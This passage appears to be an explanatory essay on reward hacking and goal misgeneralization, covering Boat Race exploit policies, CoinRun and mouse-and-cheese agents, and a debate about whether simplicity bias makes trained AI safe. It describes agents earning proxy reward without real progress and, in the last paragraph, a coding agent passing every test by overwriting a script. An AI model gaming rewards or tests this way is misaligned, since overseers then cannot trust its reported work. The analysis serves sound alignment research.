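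Ten small networks trained on the true score all sailed laps at first. After up to 120 such steps, three had become exploits that made no net progress around the track but earned a similar proxy return. In these networks, at least, a nearly level path connects the intended solution to the exploit. If no barrier separates the two, the parameters could drift from one to the other without noise having to push them over one.

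The experiment does not show how likely such a drift is, because the method deliberately searched for different behavior. On a simulated four-legged robot, the method also found policies that moved differently while earning about the same return. Random parameter changes that altered the robot's actions by the same amount cut the return by more than half. Random noise can therefore have difficulty following a path even when the return stays nearly constant along it. The experiment also did not compare how much parameter space surrounds each of the two Boat Race solutions, so it does not show which one a preference for volume would favor.

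### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes a well-known example of a simple but unintended solution. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent crosses an obstacle course to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later placed it elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end.

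The reward in CoinRun was correct, so this was not reward hacking. On the training levels, running right to the end earned the same return as seeking the coin. The agent learned to run right, which seems simpler because the network doesn't have to recognize the coin or respond to its position. Langosco and colleagues proposed a bias toward simplicity as their main explanation.

The learning coefficients from the mouse-and-cheese game fit this explanation, since the estimate was much lower for the policy that heads for the corner than for the one that goes straight to the cheese. Earlier work had shown that a mouse trained with the cheese always in the corner learns to seek the corner. When Elliott and colleagues placed the cheese at random in 60% or 70% of episodes and used a discount factor of 0.99, none of the runs settled into heading for the corner. They went directly from wandering up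 and left to seeking the cheese.

In CoinRun, moving the coin in only a couple of percent of training episodes also fixed the problem by making the agent seek the coin. If running right misses the coin in 2% of episodes, its return is just 0.02 lower. The Bayesian formula is consistent with a gap this small outweighing simplicity, given enough data. The same sensitivity is harmful when a small error in the reward gives an exploit a return 0.02 higher than that of the intended behavior.

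### Is the simplest function the safe one?

Zack M. Davis, who writes about AI and rationality, used the CoinRun result in an online debate about how to explain AI risk. The debate began with an essay that pictured the training data as a simple shape and the trained AI as one of many complicated shapes that would pass the same tests. Davis objected that training does not choose among these shapes at random. Simple functions use fewer parameters or still work when some parameters are wrong, so they fill large basins that gradient descent tends to find. He concluded that anyone who predicts misalignment must show that the simplest function that fits the data is misaligned.

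The essay's author accepted that networks favor simple functions but doubted that the preference was strong enough to solve the problem. Another critic said the argument does not show that the simplest function is safe. People do not know which functions are simplest for the data they choose, and a function that looks strange to them may be simple in a way they do not recognize. Davis acknowledged that this happens with image classifiers, which often rely on patterns that predict the labels but make no sense to people.

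Davis mainly cared about whether training is predictable enough to study. Researchers have found low-loss paths between separately trained networks, and different networks learn similar internal representations. Davis took these results as evidence that the outcome of training is much more regular than a random draw from all the functions that fit the data. A critic in a related discussion replied that even after weighting solutions by any reasonable measure of simplicity, those that generalize badly still outweigh those that generalize well. Davis answered that this argument would also predict failure where deep learning succeeds. For example, language models can follow instructions in other languages after instruction training in English, and CoinRun agents learned to seek the coin even though its position varied in only a small share of training episodes.

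Davis did not claim that alignment is easy. One danger Davis described is that a reward model reinforces the wrong behavior, so training produces more of it. This differs from the danger discussed in the essay, in which training rewards the right behavior but the AI learns something else. Davis's argument about basins gives no reason to expect training to avoid an exploit that earns more reward, because such an exploit fits the proxy reward better than honest work does.

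Anyone who relies on flatness to prevent reward hacking also bears the burden of proof that Davis describes. They must show that the intended solution is simpler or flatter than the exploit for their particular reward and network. This may well be true when the exploit depends on one oddly formatted answer, but it is less plausible when a coding agent can pass every test by overwriting the same script.
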